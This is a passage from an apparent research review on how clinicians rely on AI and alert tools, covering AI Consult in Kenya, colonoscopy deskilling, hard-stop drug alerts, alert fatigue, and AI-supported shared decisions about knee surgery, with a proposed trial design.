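Clinicians had learned something, but it could have been how to treat patients better or how to write notes that satisfied the AI. Reviewers found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the AI's final rating of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 20% where it was green, so a clinician who triggers fewer red alerts about diagnosis is probably making fewer diagnostic errors. For the choice of tests, though, the colour had no clear relation to the reviewers' ratings.

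Other evidence suggests that part of the improvement was in how clinicians wrote their notes. Treatment errors were 22% and 19% less common with the tool when two OpenAI models rated the records, compared with 13% when physicians did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have adapted their notes to suit a language model, since one was checking their work all day. Some of what clinicians learned may also have been simple, such as remembering to enter the patient's temperature. That is a good habit and leads to fewer red alerts, but it does not necessarily make someone better at diagnosis.

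Clinicians could become dependent on the tool in two ways. They might write careless first drafts because they expect the AI to catch their mistakes. If so, first-response red alerts would have become more common, but they became less common over 11 weeks. Clinicians might also come to need the alerts in a way that shows only when the alerts stop. Neither Kenyan study measured how the same clinicians performed after losing the tool, and Obong'o and colleagues name dependence as an important risk that they did not examine.

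### Skill loss in colonoscopy

A Polish study did look at clinicians' work without the AI they had become used to. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. The AI was switched on only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

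Before they had the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible, according to Fortune (2025).

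The study did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI or not, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors were busier, and the new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons the adjustment missed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

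On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was also below the original 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. The pattern could mean that doctors lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it, or that the patients changed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after.

Even if AI caused the drop, a lapse in attention seems a more plausible explanation than "deskilling". The doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experts' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. Doctors who are used to AI monitoring the screen may search less carefully when it is off. That would still harm patients, but it should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

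*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, describes the study as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from polyp-detecting AI over time.

The Kenyan and Polish results are compatible, because Penda's clinicians improved while they had the tool and the Polish doctors did worse on days without it. The tools also differ in when they respond. The polyp detector marks the screen while the doctor is still searching, so the doctor can wait for the mark. AI Consult responds only after the clinician has written something, so clinicians keep practising the first step themselves. That might protect their skills, but nobody has compared the two designs directly.

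Penda could easily test whether clinicians depend on the tool because its AI can check notes without showing alerts. It could hide the alerts from some clinicians who have used them for months and measure how often they would have received red alerts. If the rate stayed near 35%, clinicians would have kept what they learned. If it rose to 45% or higher, the improvement would have depended on the tool. Physicians would also need to review these visits, since a low rate could mean only that clinicians still remember how to write notes that avoid red alerts.

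## Hard-stop alerts in prescribing and the cost of interruption

Hospital ordering systems show a warning when a doctor orders a drug that interacts dangerously with another or that the patient is allergic to, but doctors usually override it. In 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a randomised trial of a warning that was much harder to override. Clinicians complied with it far more often, but an ethics board ended the trial early because four patients had treatment delayed or omitted.

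### The Philadelphia trial

The alert used fixed rules, not AI, to warn clinicians about combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, a trade-press article on the trial, the alert appeared whenever a clinician ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both together.

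Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, reproduce the alert, in which combining warfarin with the antibiotic was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Its instructions were for clinicians ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first, and for those with an urgent need for the antibiotic to contact the pharmacy. Clinicians could also get past the alert by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems, but they did this for only seven alerts. The researchers called the alert a "nearly hard stop" because of these two ways around it.

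The trial included 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians. Half got the alert, and the other half continued with usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned anyone who prescribed the two drugs together. The desired response was for the clinician not to reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| Result | Alert | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who triggered an alert | 55 | 45 |
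| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 (not shown to the clinician) |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

Clinicians reordered the drug after 43% of alerts, compared with 86% under usual practice, so the alert halved reordering. Strom and Schinnar write that it made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure is the reduction in odds.

The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the alert's advantage. If pharmacists usually phoned later than that, the measure missed most of what their calls achieved. It may also have counted some clinicians who followed the alert as having ignored it. In the alert group, 78 of the 83 reorders were for warfarin, and these would include any from clinicians who stopped the antibiotic as instructed and then ordered warfarin again.

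A desired response was also not always good for the patient. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient never got it as preventive treatment. Two others got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. Strom and Schinnar found no infection or clot in the four patients' records that the delays could have caused. But the alert appeared for only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had treatment delayed or omitted. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

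The university's ethics board judged this serious enough to stop the trial after six months. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group the alert, because the alert seemed so certain to work. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the alert did more good than harm, since they did not establish how many bleeds it prevented.

The four cases resemble over-reliance, although the alert correctly identified a drug interaction. The rule did not factor in how badly a patient needed the drug, so an accurate warning could still lead to the wrong decision. The alert would have counted as successful if a clinician gave up on an order for ten minutes, even if the order was necessary.

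### Grades of interruption

Designers can choose among several grades of interruption, which differ in what the clinician must do before continuing. Most of the timings below come from an analysis of 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics, *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019).

| Grade | What the clinician must do | Median time | What it secures |
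|---|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing | None, if ignored | The information is available |
| Alert that can be dismissed | Click once | 2 to 4 seconds | The warning was on the screen |
| Alert that demands a reason | Choose or type a reason | 6 to 7 seconds | A recorded reason, true or not |
| Hard stop | Change the order or give an accepted response | Not measured; in Philadelphia, often a phone call | The order does not go through by default |

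The terms "hard stop" and "soft stop" have no standard definitions. In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a hard stop prevents doctors from ordering a scan that does not meet guidelines, and a soft stop lets them continue if they give a reason. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a hard stop is any alert that requires a response. By that definition, even AI Consult's red alerts would be hard stops.

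Passive notices don't interrupt clinicians, but they are easy to miss. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* reports that clinicians responded much more to interruptive alerts than to passive ones. Postponing the interruptive alert did not save time, partly because it came back. Passive notices may get more attention from clinicians who choose to open them. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, a third of the passive alerts that primary care doctors opened led them straight to the patient's record. The rest stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds, several times longer than the typical pop-up at Duke. However, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found supporting randomised trials only for interruptive alerts.

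At Duke, requiring clinicians to give a reason when responding to an alert added two to five seconds to the time they spent on it. The extra time doesn't show that the requirement made anyone think harder, because clinicians spent some of it choosing or typing the reason, and alerts about patient safety were more likely to require one. Elias and colleagues could not tell whether clinicians who spent longer on an alert made better decisions. They also had to leave out drug-interaction alerts because the system recorded no usable times for them.

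### Override rates and the reasons clinicians enter

Clinicians override an estimated 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts on average, according to *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate varied from 3.2% to over 90%, too widely to establish how often overriding is a mistake. Only five of the 44 studies in the review measured patient outcomes.

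Drug-allergy alerts can fare even worse. Clinicians at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts they received in 2023 (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*). Most of the alerts were probably unnecessary. Only 9.7% were for the exact drug listed as an allergy, and the rest were for a related drug. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert.

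The Birmingham system asked clinicians for a reason each time they overrode an alert. Clinicians chose "Interaction noted, will take precautions" for 43% of overrides, and three stock reasons accounted for 87%. Doctors told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expected a false alarm and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default.

Many of the reasons clinicians give for overriding an alert are promises to do something later. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of alerts about high blood pressure in kidney patients, clinicians overrode 59.6% of the alerts. For 88% of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These plans may have been sensible, but the stated reasons don't show whether clinicians carried them out. O'Sullivan and colleagues likewise found that common reasons such as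 "Will monitor" gave little information about why clinicians rejected a warning.

Clinicians respond selectively to some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts over five years. The published counts imply that they overrode 60% when the patient had taken one of these painkillers before, but only 4% when the patient had not. In Birmingham, by contrast, clinicians overrode 98.9% of alerts for drugs the patient had already received and 98.8% of the others.

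### What alert fatigue means

A high override rate does not by itself show alert fatigue, because clinicians should override false alarms. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, define alert fatigue as dismissing alerts because there are too many or they are irrelevant. Of the 22 systematic reviews they examined, only one had a working measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. They propose looking for a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, after ruling out other causes.

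Ray and colleagues also suggest that fatigue is more likely where override rates are similar for every kind of alert. The Birmingham data fit this description, since clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, only slightly less than the overall rate. They may have been right nearly every time, given how many patients had already taken the drug. But clinicians who have learned to expect false alarms are also likely to dismiss the occasional real one.

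The best evidence on how the number of alerts affects clinicians' responses is older. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference.

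A 30% drop in the acceptance rate is large enough that adding a reminder can reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit, about what the typical clinician in the study received, and accepts one of them on average. With four reminders, the expected number accepted falls to 0.93 (4 × 0.7 ÷ 3). Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not add reminders experimentally, so the true effect of a fourth reminder could be smaller.

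It is less clear whether responses to an alert decline as it becomes familiar. In Philadelphia, desired responses were most common in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the alert group still did better at the end. At Duke, the median time clinicians spent on a new blood-pressure alert fell from 10 seconds to 6 by the third month. That alert required a reason, so clinicians may have become quicker at choosing one, or may have stopped thinking about it. Ancker and colleagues found no decline in acceptance of six newly introduced reminders.

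The timing of an alert also matters. One doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart with a specific goal and not wanting to deal with an alert about something else at that moment.

Hospitals find it easier to add alerts than to remove them. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 staff at a Boston hospital. Clinicians wanted the degree of interruption to match the risk. Staff who managed the alerts worried more about missing a danger than about warning too often, and one considered an alert "really good" if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time. The hospital had little capacity to review old alerts.

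### What carries over to AI prompts

Unlike drug alerts, which push clinicians to accept a machine's warning, prompts against over-reliance are meant to make them question a machine's advice. The Philadelphia trial shows that effort can strongly influence a decision, and this influence can favor either accepting or rejecting advice. If doctors have to give a reason only when they reject the AI's diagnosis, accepting it becomes easier, which could increase over-reliance. To reduce over-reliance, the extra step has to apply to acceptance as well.

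*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reports that a confirmation step increased simulated clinicians' acceptance of an AI's mental-health assessments by 23%. The published algorithm turns some of the simulated clinicians' weaker disagreements into acceptances, so the result follows at least partly from the researchers' assumptions and isn't evidence of how psychologists would behave.

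Prompts against over-reliance on AI are also harder to target than drug alerts. A drug alert can name the two conflicting drugs, which the prescriber can then check, but a prompt against over-reliance usually appears without anyone knowing whether the AI is wrong. If the AI is right nine times in ten and the prompt appears every time, nine in ten prompts interrupt a clinician who could safely have accepted the advice. Clinicians may then learn to dismiss the prompt, as the Birmingham doctors dismissed allergy alerts.

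Clinicians can come to answer required prompts by reflex, whether the prompt is a prescribing alert or a question about AI advice. A doctor who clicks "will monitor" out of habit could just as easily type "agree with AI" beneath a diagnosis. To detect this, hospitals can check whether responses get faster or more uniform over time, and whether clinicians still respond differently when the advice is wrong.

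The delays in Philadelphia are less relevant to most AI prompts, because the software there blocked treatment, whereas a question about a diagnosis delays the clinician only for as long as it takes to answer. They would be more relevant if a hospital required a colleague's approval before anyone could act on an AI's advice or reject it. Clinicians may accept such a strict design if it is used rarely. TechTarget, a trade publisher, summarised a review of hard stops in which one study attributed clinicians' acceptance of the alerts to their low frequency.

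### The daily cost of a 20-second prompt

If each prompt takes 20 seconds, a clinician who makes 60 AI-assisted decisions a day spends 20 minutes a day on prompts, or about 73 hours over 220 working days. By comparison, the median clinician at Duke spent 49 seconds a month on inpatient pop-ups. Elias and colleagues conclude that time alone is unlikely to explain alert fatigue and that the interruption itself may matter more, so 20 minutes understates the burden. Users also dislike demanding designs, which adds to the burden.

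Whether the time is well spent depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that the prompt reduces acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points, as in the Harvard meal experiment, and never causes anyone to reject right advice:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Wrong recommendations per day | Wrong acceptances prevented per day | Time per wrong acceptance prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 | 2.4 | 8 minutes |
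| 10% | 6 | 1.0 | 21 minutes |
| 2% | 1.2 | 0.2 | 104 minutes |

Spending twenty-one minutes to prevent one error might be worthwhile if the error is a missed cancer, but not if a colleague would have caught it an hour later. As AI becomes more accurate, the same prompt takes more time for each error it prevents.

Showing the prompt on only six of the 60 decisions would reduce the time spent on it to two minutes a day. If the software chose those six at random, the prompt would also prevent only a tenth as many errors, so the time spent per error prevented would stay the same. Showing fewer prompts is worthwhile only if the software can identify the cases in which the AI is most likely to be wrong.

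## Bringing the patient into a decision informed by AI

Besides the software prompts described so far, a conversation with the patient can make a clinician pause to question an AI's estimate, and the patient may have information that the AI lacks. In two randomised trials at a university in Texas, patients considering knee surgery rated their decision-making process more highly when they had an AI-enabled decision aid, and their consultations were not significantly longer. But researchers do not appear to have measured whether involving the patient makes clinicians less likely to accept wrong AI advice.

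### The steps of a shared decision

*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes how a clinician and a patient share a decision in four steps:

1. They recognise that there is a decision to make.
2. They compare the reasonable options.
3. They talk about the consequences that matter to the patient.
4. They agree on a plan that fits what the patient, once informed, prefers.

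An AI estimate is usually used in the second and third steps. For example, someone with a worn knee might learn that surgery has an 80% chance of clearly improving it and a 3% chance of a serious complication. These numbers aren't enough to make the choice, because some people would take that risk to walk without pain, while others would rather live with the pain than spend months recovering.

A review, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, advises surgeons to first confirm that the model applies to their patient. They should then give the patient the result as a number of people out of a total over a stated period, explain how uncertain it is, and describe the same outcomes for every option. The AI should not guess the patient's values from demographic data.

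Over-reliance is harder to recognise here than in diagnosis. An estimated 80% chance of improvement after surgery can still be correct if a patient does not improve, since one in five such patients is expected not to. The clearest errors are estimates based on false or incomplete information about the patient.

### Two trials of a decision aid for knee surgery

*Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) tested a tool called Joint Insights on adults with advanced knee osteoarthritis who were candidates for a knee replacement. It was an early randomised trial of AI in this kind of decision. The patient's preferences matter a great deal because exercise, injections and weight loss can also help, and about a fifth of patients get no meaningful improvement from the operation.

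The researchers randomised 145 patients and analysed 129. The control group read digital educational material about the disease and its treatments. The other group read the same material and then rated how much pain relief they wanted, how committed they were to recovering from an operation, and how much surgical risk they would accept. After giving these ratings, they received a personal report with the AI's estimates of the benefits and risks of surgery. The surgeon received the report at the same time and went through it with the patient.

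The main outcome was a decision process score, based on five questions that patients answered before leaving the clinic. It reflects whether patients felt they had a choice, how fully the surgeon discussed the pros and cons of each treatment, and whether the surgeon asked what they wanted. The team later ran a larger trial of the same tool (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025, *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*).

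| Measure | 2021: decision aid | 2021: education only | 2025: decision aid | 2025: education only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 69 | 60 | 101 | 100 |
| Decision process score (out of 100) | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Gave less than full marks on a separate survey of shared decision-making | 12% | 47% | 32% | 41% |
| Average consultation | 27.1 min | 24.9 min | 24.0 min | 22.5 min |
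| Had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |

The decision process score was 20 points higher with the aid in the first trial (95% confidence interval 14.2 to 26.1) and 13 points higher in the second (5.2 to 20.3). Results from the separate survey clearly favoured the aid only in the first trial. The difference in consultation time could be due to chance in both trials, though the second trial's result is compatible with consultations up to four minutes longer with the aid. The researchers timed only the surgeon's visit, not the time patients spent on the modules beforehand.

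The trials don't show that the AI estimate caused the improvement. Patients given the aid also completed the preference exercise, which might have produced the same result without the estimate. A third group given the education and the exercise but no estimate would have separated the effect of the estimate from that of the exercise.

The surgeons also knew which patients had the aid, and one of the two surgeons in the second trial, Kevin Bozic, had helped develop it. He and Jayakumar report no personal financial interest in the tool, though their university has a royalty agreement with the company behind it. A surgeon who believes in a decision aid may have better conversations with patients who have used it. The conversations evidently changed for other reasons too, because patients who received only education in the second trial scored higher than patients who had the aid in the first.

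In the second trial, patients who had used the aid rated their knees 22 points better on a 100-point scale than the control group did six to nine months later. The advantage in the first trial was 5 points at four to six months. The 22-point difference is hard to believe, because surgeons hope for a gain of more than 20 points from a successful operation, and only ten more patients had an operation in the aid group than in the control group. Patients also knew which group they were in and rated their own knees, so the finding needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

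Neither trial measured over-reliance, although the AI must sometimes have misled people. If one patient benefits from surgery and another does not, the model gives the higher chance of benefit to the right one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also can't predict how a patient would fare without surgery, because its developers trained it on data from more than 700,000 people who had all had the operation.

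### An estimate that nobody opened

An AI estimate can influence a conversation only if someone mentions the estimate. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) studied 76 people in Berlin whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. For half of them, the physician could open a page in the patient's record showing an AI's estimate of the risk that the kidney would fail within a year. Over the next 12 months, 39% of these patients recalled discussing what treatment would follow a failure, compared with 40% of the others.

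The model predicted failures well, but only one physician reported using it at every visit. The others reported using it at no more than 30% of visits. They said they lacked time, saw no immediate use for the score, and had to leave their normal workflow to find it. The control group also talked about treatment far more often than the 10% to 15% the researchers expected, which made a benefit harder to detect. In the knee trials, by contrast, the surgeon and patient had to review the report together. A hospital that wants the patient to act as a check would have to build that joint review into the visit.

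### How a conversation could expose a wrong estimate

A clinician can accept a number without knowing what it means, but explaining it to a patient takes more understanding. To tell a patient that 80 in 100 people like her improve, the surgeon needs to know how those people resemble her. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports that patients may expect physicians to compare the AI's output with their own judgement and relate it to the patient's concerns. That expectation could work like a cognitive forcing function, and the patient can also ask follow-up questions.

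The patient may also supply facts that the model lacked. The knee model uses age, sex, weight, smoking, other illnesses, the X-ray grade, knee function, mental health, and recent emergency visits and hospital stays. A patient might say that she stopped smoking last year, or that she spent a week in a hospital whose records the clinic can't see. She might also mention something the model doesn't use, such as having nobody at home to help her after an operation. *A Relational Framework* describes research in which clinicians worried about such omitted risk factors.

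Discussing an AI estimate with the patient can give clinicians new information, an advantage over software prompts that ask them to think harder about what they already have. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tracked physicians' eyes in a simulated intensive care ward and found that unsafe AI advice did not make them look back at the patient's chart or monitor any more than safe advice did. Discussing the estimate would at least return the clinician's attention to the patient.

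However, patients can correct only what they know about. A patient can point out that her medication list is out of date, but not that the software has mistaken a blood vessel for a tumour. The check therefore seems most promising for predictions based on medical history and daily life, and least promising for image reading, where much of the evidence on over-reliance comes from.

Many patients may also hesitate to challenge the clinician. *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care* describes UK research in which patients wanted to be able to contest an AI's decisions, but most expected doctors to keep the final say and protect them from harm. Limited medical knowledge can make people less willing to take part. The Berlin patients, who had lived with kidney disease for years, were more assertive. At the start of the trial, 92% wanted to make or share the treatment decision,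 and 8% wanted to leave it to the doctor.

### How a shared number could anchor two people

A number on a shared screen might instead anchor both the patient and the clinician. If both start from 80%, the patient will probably ask about the operation, and perhaps neither will ask whether the 80% is right. The clinician may then take the patient's agreement as support for the estimate, even though the patient's opinion came from the same screen. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), a study of care for people at risk of heart disease, health professionals worried that patients might also rely too much on AI.

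Sharing the number with the patient also makes it harder for the clinician to reject. Clinicians at Penda Health found it awkward to retract a plan they had already explained, and a surgeon who begins to doubt an estimate halfway through a consultation is in a similar position. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) raises a related problem in lung cancer screening, where patients may lose confidence in a radiologist whose reading differs from the AI's. A clinician who fears this has a reason to go along with the AI in front of the patient.

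The number may also narrow the conversation to what the model predicts. *Can health technologies be “care optimizers”?* argues that such predictions steer clinicians towards managing risk, which can fit badly with care built around the individual patient. The knee report has a similar problem, because it gives probabilities for surgery but not for exercise or injections.

The surgery rates in the two knee trials are consistent with anchoring. The rates did not differ significantly between the groups in either trial, but with the trials combined, 41 of 170 patients with the aid had a knee replacement (24%), compared with 22 of 160 without it (14%). By a rough calculation, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. But more surgery isn't necessarily worse, because the aid may have helped people who stood to benefit choose the operation. In the second trial, patients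 who had used the aid were also more likely to get the treatment they preferred (91% against 76%).

Another trial suggests that an estimate alone has little influence on patients. *Predictive Tool Use and Willingness for Surgery in Patients With Knee Osteoarthritis* (2024) randomised 211 patients to use an online predictive tool or receive usual care, and six months later found no significant difference between the groups in willingness to have surgery.

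Showing the AI's estimates later might reduce anchoring while keeping the benefits of the conversation. In Joint Insights, patients already record their preferences before they see the estimates. The surgeon could also state a rough expectation first, which would extend the judgement-first design to both people. Jayakumar and colleagues did not vary the order, so its effect is unknown.

### Whether a second person helps

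Experiments outside medicine have compared individuals with pairs or groups, and their results conflict. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes a flight simulation in which students worked alone or in pairs with an automated aid. The aid gave six wrong instructions, all of which the students could have checked against instruments they knew were accurate. On average they followed 3.25 of the six, and having a partner made no significant difference. The study later appeared in a journal as *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

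Skitka also tested a simple prompt, showing half of the participants the word "Verify" with every instruction. The prompt had no significant effect either. Only training that explained errors of omission and commission helped. Participants who received it followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who received ordinary training.

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), 326 online participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Groups who discussed each case followed the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. Some groups used it as a tiebreaker when members disagreed. A clinician and patient who want different things could use an AI's estimate the same way, although a probability of benefit can't resolve a disagreement about what is worth the risk.

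*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with 46 students and a simulated AI that was wrong on 6 of 19 logic puzzles. Groups of four were less likely than individuals to give up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Groups that talked before seeing the AI's answer were the least likely to do this, but they also tended to reject more good advice. There were only six groups, so the result is tentative.

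The students in Natali's groups had each tried the puzzle alone first, so they brought independent answers to the discussion. Skitka's co-pilots were busy with multiplication problems when they were supposed to be monitoring the flight. Perhaps a second person helps only if they have formed their own view and are paying enough attention to offer it. Patients usually meet both conditions when discussing their own lives, but neither when the task is reading a scan.

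### A study that would settle the question

In the closest existing experiment, by Festor and colleagues, 38 intensive care physicians chose drug doses for a mannequin before and after seeing AI advice. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones. In some of the unsafe cases, a researcher playing the nurse then used a script to try to change the physician's mind, and succeeded 5% of the time.

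That figure is weak evidence of how well patients could serve as a check. Most physicians had already decided to stop the unsafe dose, so the nurse was usually arguing for the worse decision. The nurse also had no new facts to offer.

A direct test could use simulated consultations, with actors as patients, because planting errors in real care would be unethical. Surgeons would read a patient's record, write down their own estimate of the chance that surgery would help, and then work under one of three conditions:

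| Group | What happens |
|---|---|
| Private estimate | The surgeon interviews the patient, sees the AI's estimate and decides alone |
| Explained estimate | The surgeon interviews the patient, sees the estimate and explains it to the patient before deciding |
| Shared screen | Surgeon and patient see the estimate from the start and discuss it before deciding |

Comparing the first two groups would show whether explaining the estimate helps, and comparing the last two would show whether seeing it early does harm. All three groups would need equal time, so that a longer second look could not explain differences between them.

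Some estimates would be right and some wrong. Half of the errors would come from a fact missing from the record that the patient knows, such as an old knee infection, and half from something she could not know, such as a misgraded X-ray. The actors would mention the missing fact only if the surgeon asked about it or explained what the estimate was based on.

Festor and colleagues used a measure that would suit this experiment. It divides the change in the clinician's estimate by the gap between the AI's estimate and the clinician's first one:

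influence = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A score of 0 means the surgeon ignored the AI's estimate, and 1 means they adopted it. A surgeon who starts at 50%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and ends at 65% has a score of 0.5. If the conversation works as a check, it should reduce the influence of wrong estimates and leave the influence of right ones about the same. If it reduces both, it has only made surgeons more sceptical of the AI.

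The study would have to be large. Suppose an estimate counts as accepted when the influence score is above 0.5, and surgeons accept 60% of wrong estimates when they decide alone. Detecting a fall to 45% would take about 170 judgements of wrong estimates in each group. If each surgeon made two, the study would need at least 85 surgeons per group. Comparing the two kinds of error separately would take about twice as many.
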